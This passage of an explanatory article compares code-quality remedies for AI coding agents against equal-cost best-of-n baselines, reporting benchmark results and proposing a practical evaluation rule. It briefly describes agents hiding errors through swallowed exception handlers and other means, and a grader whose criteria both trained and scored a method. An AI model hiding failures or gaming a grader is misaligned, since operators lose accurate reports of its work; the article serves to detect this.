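A broader comparison tested 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. On the main measure of what each technique was meant to improve, one clearly beat best-of-n, 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two clear wins. Yet 51 beat a single attempt, the comparison that many papers report.

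The techniques in this broader test used from one to 16 calls, while the main baseline averaged about four. Kadam therefore also compared each family of techniques with a baseline closer to its typical number of calls. With these baselines, the number of techniques that came out ahead rose only from 16 to 19, counting leads within the margin of error.

With both Gemma models, drawing more attempts in best-of-n lowered the success rate on HumanEval+'s hidden tests, probably because the ranking sometimes chose a tidy program with errors that the visible examples didn't reveal. Most of these experiments used short programs, but on DeepSWE each attempt is a complete agent run. There, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks with one run and 71.9% with the best of four, a difference within the margin of error. Kadam didn't report whether the chosen repository changes were tidier.

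### A practical rule

A remedy is worth adopting if, at the same total cost, it beats the best of several ordinary attempts on a measure it doesn't use, without failing more hidden tests.

An operator considering a reviewer agent that triples the cost of each task should compare it with three runs of the plain agent on each of a set of past tasks. For each task, the operator should discard the plain agent's attempts that fail the visible tests and keep the remaining one with the fewest analyser findings. If the reviewer also works from analyser findings, the comparison should use another measure, such as total branches or the judgement of developers who don't know which version is which.

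The rule raises questions about the remedies with the best results so far. Chapados and colleagues compared complexity reports with a general reminder, but not with choosing the simplest of several runs. The report used few extra tokens, so it might well be the better option, and an operator could test this cheaply. Gagar's higher success rate is stronger evidence than its higher quality score, because the same grader criteria determined both the credit in training and the score afterwards.

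To reduce swallowed errors, the operator can have the script choose the passing attempt that adds the fewest handlers that hide a failure, and use size only to break ties. Because an agent can also hide an error without writing a handler, the operator should then disconnect the database or supply a malformed price to check whether the chosen version reports the failure.
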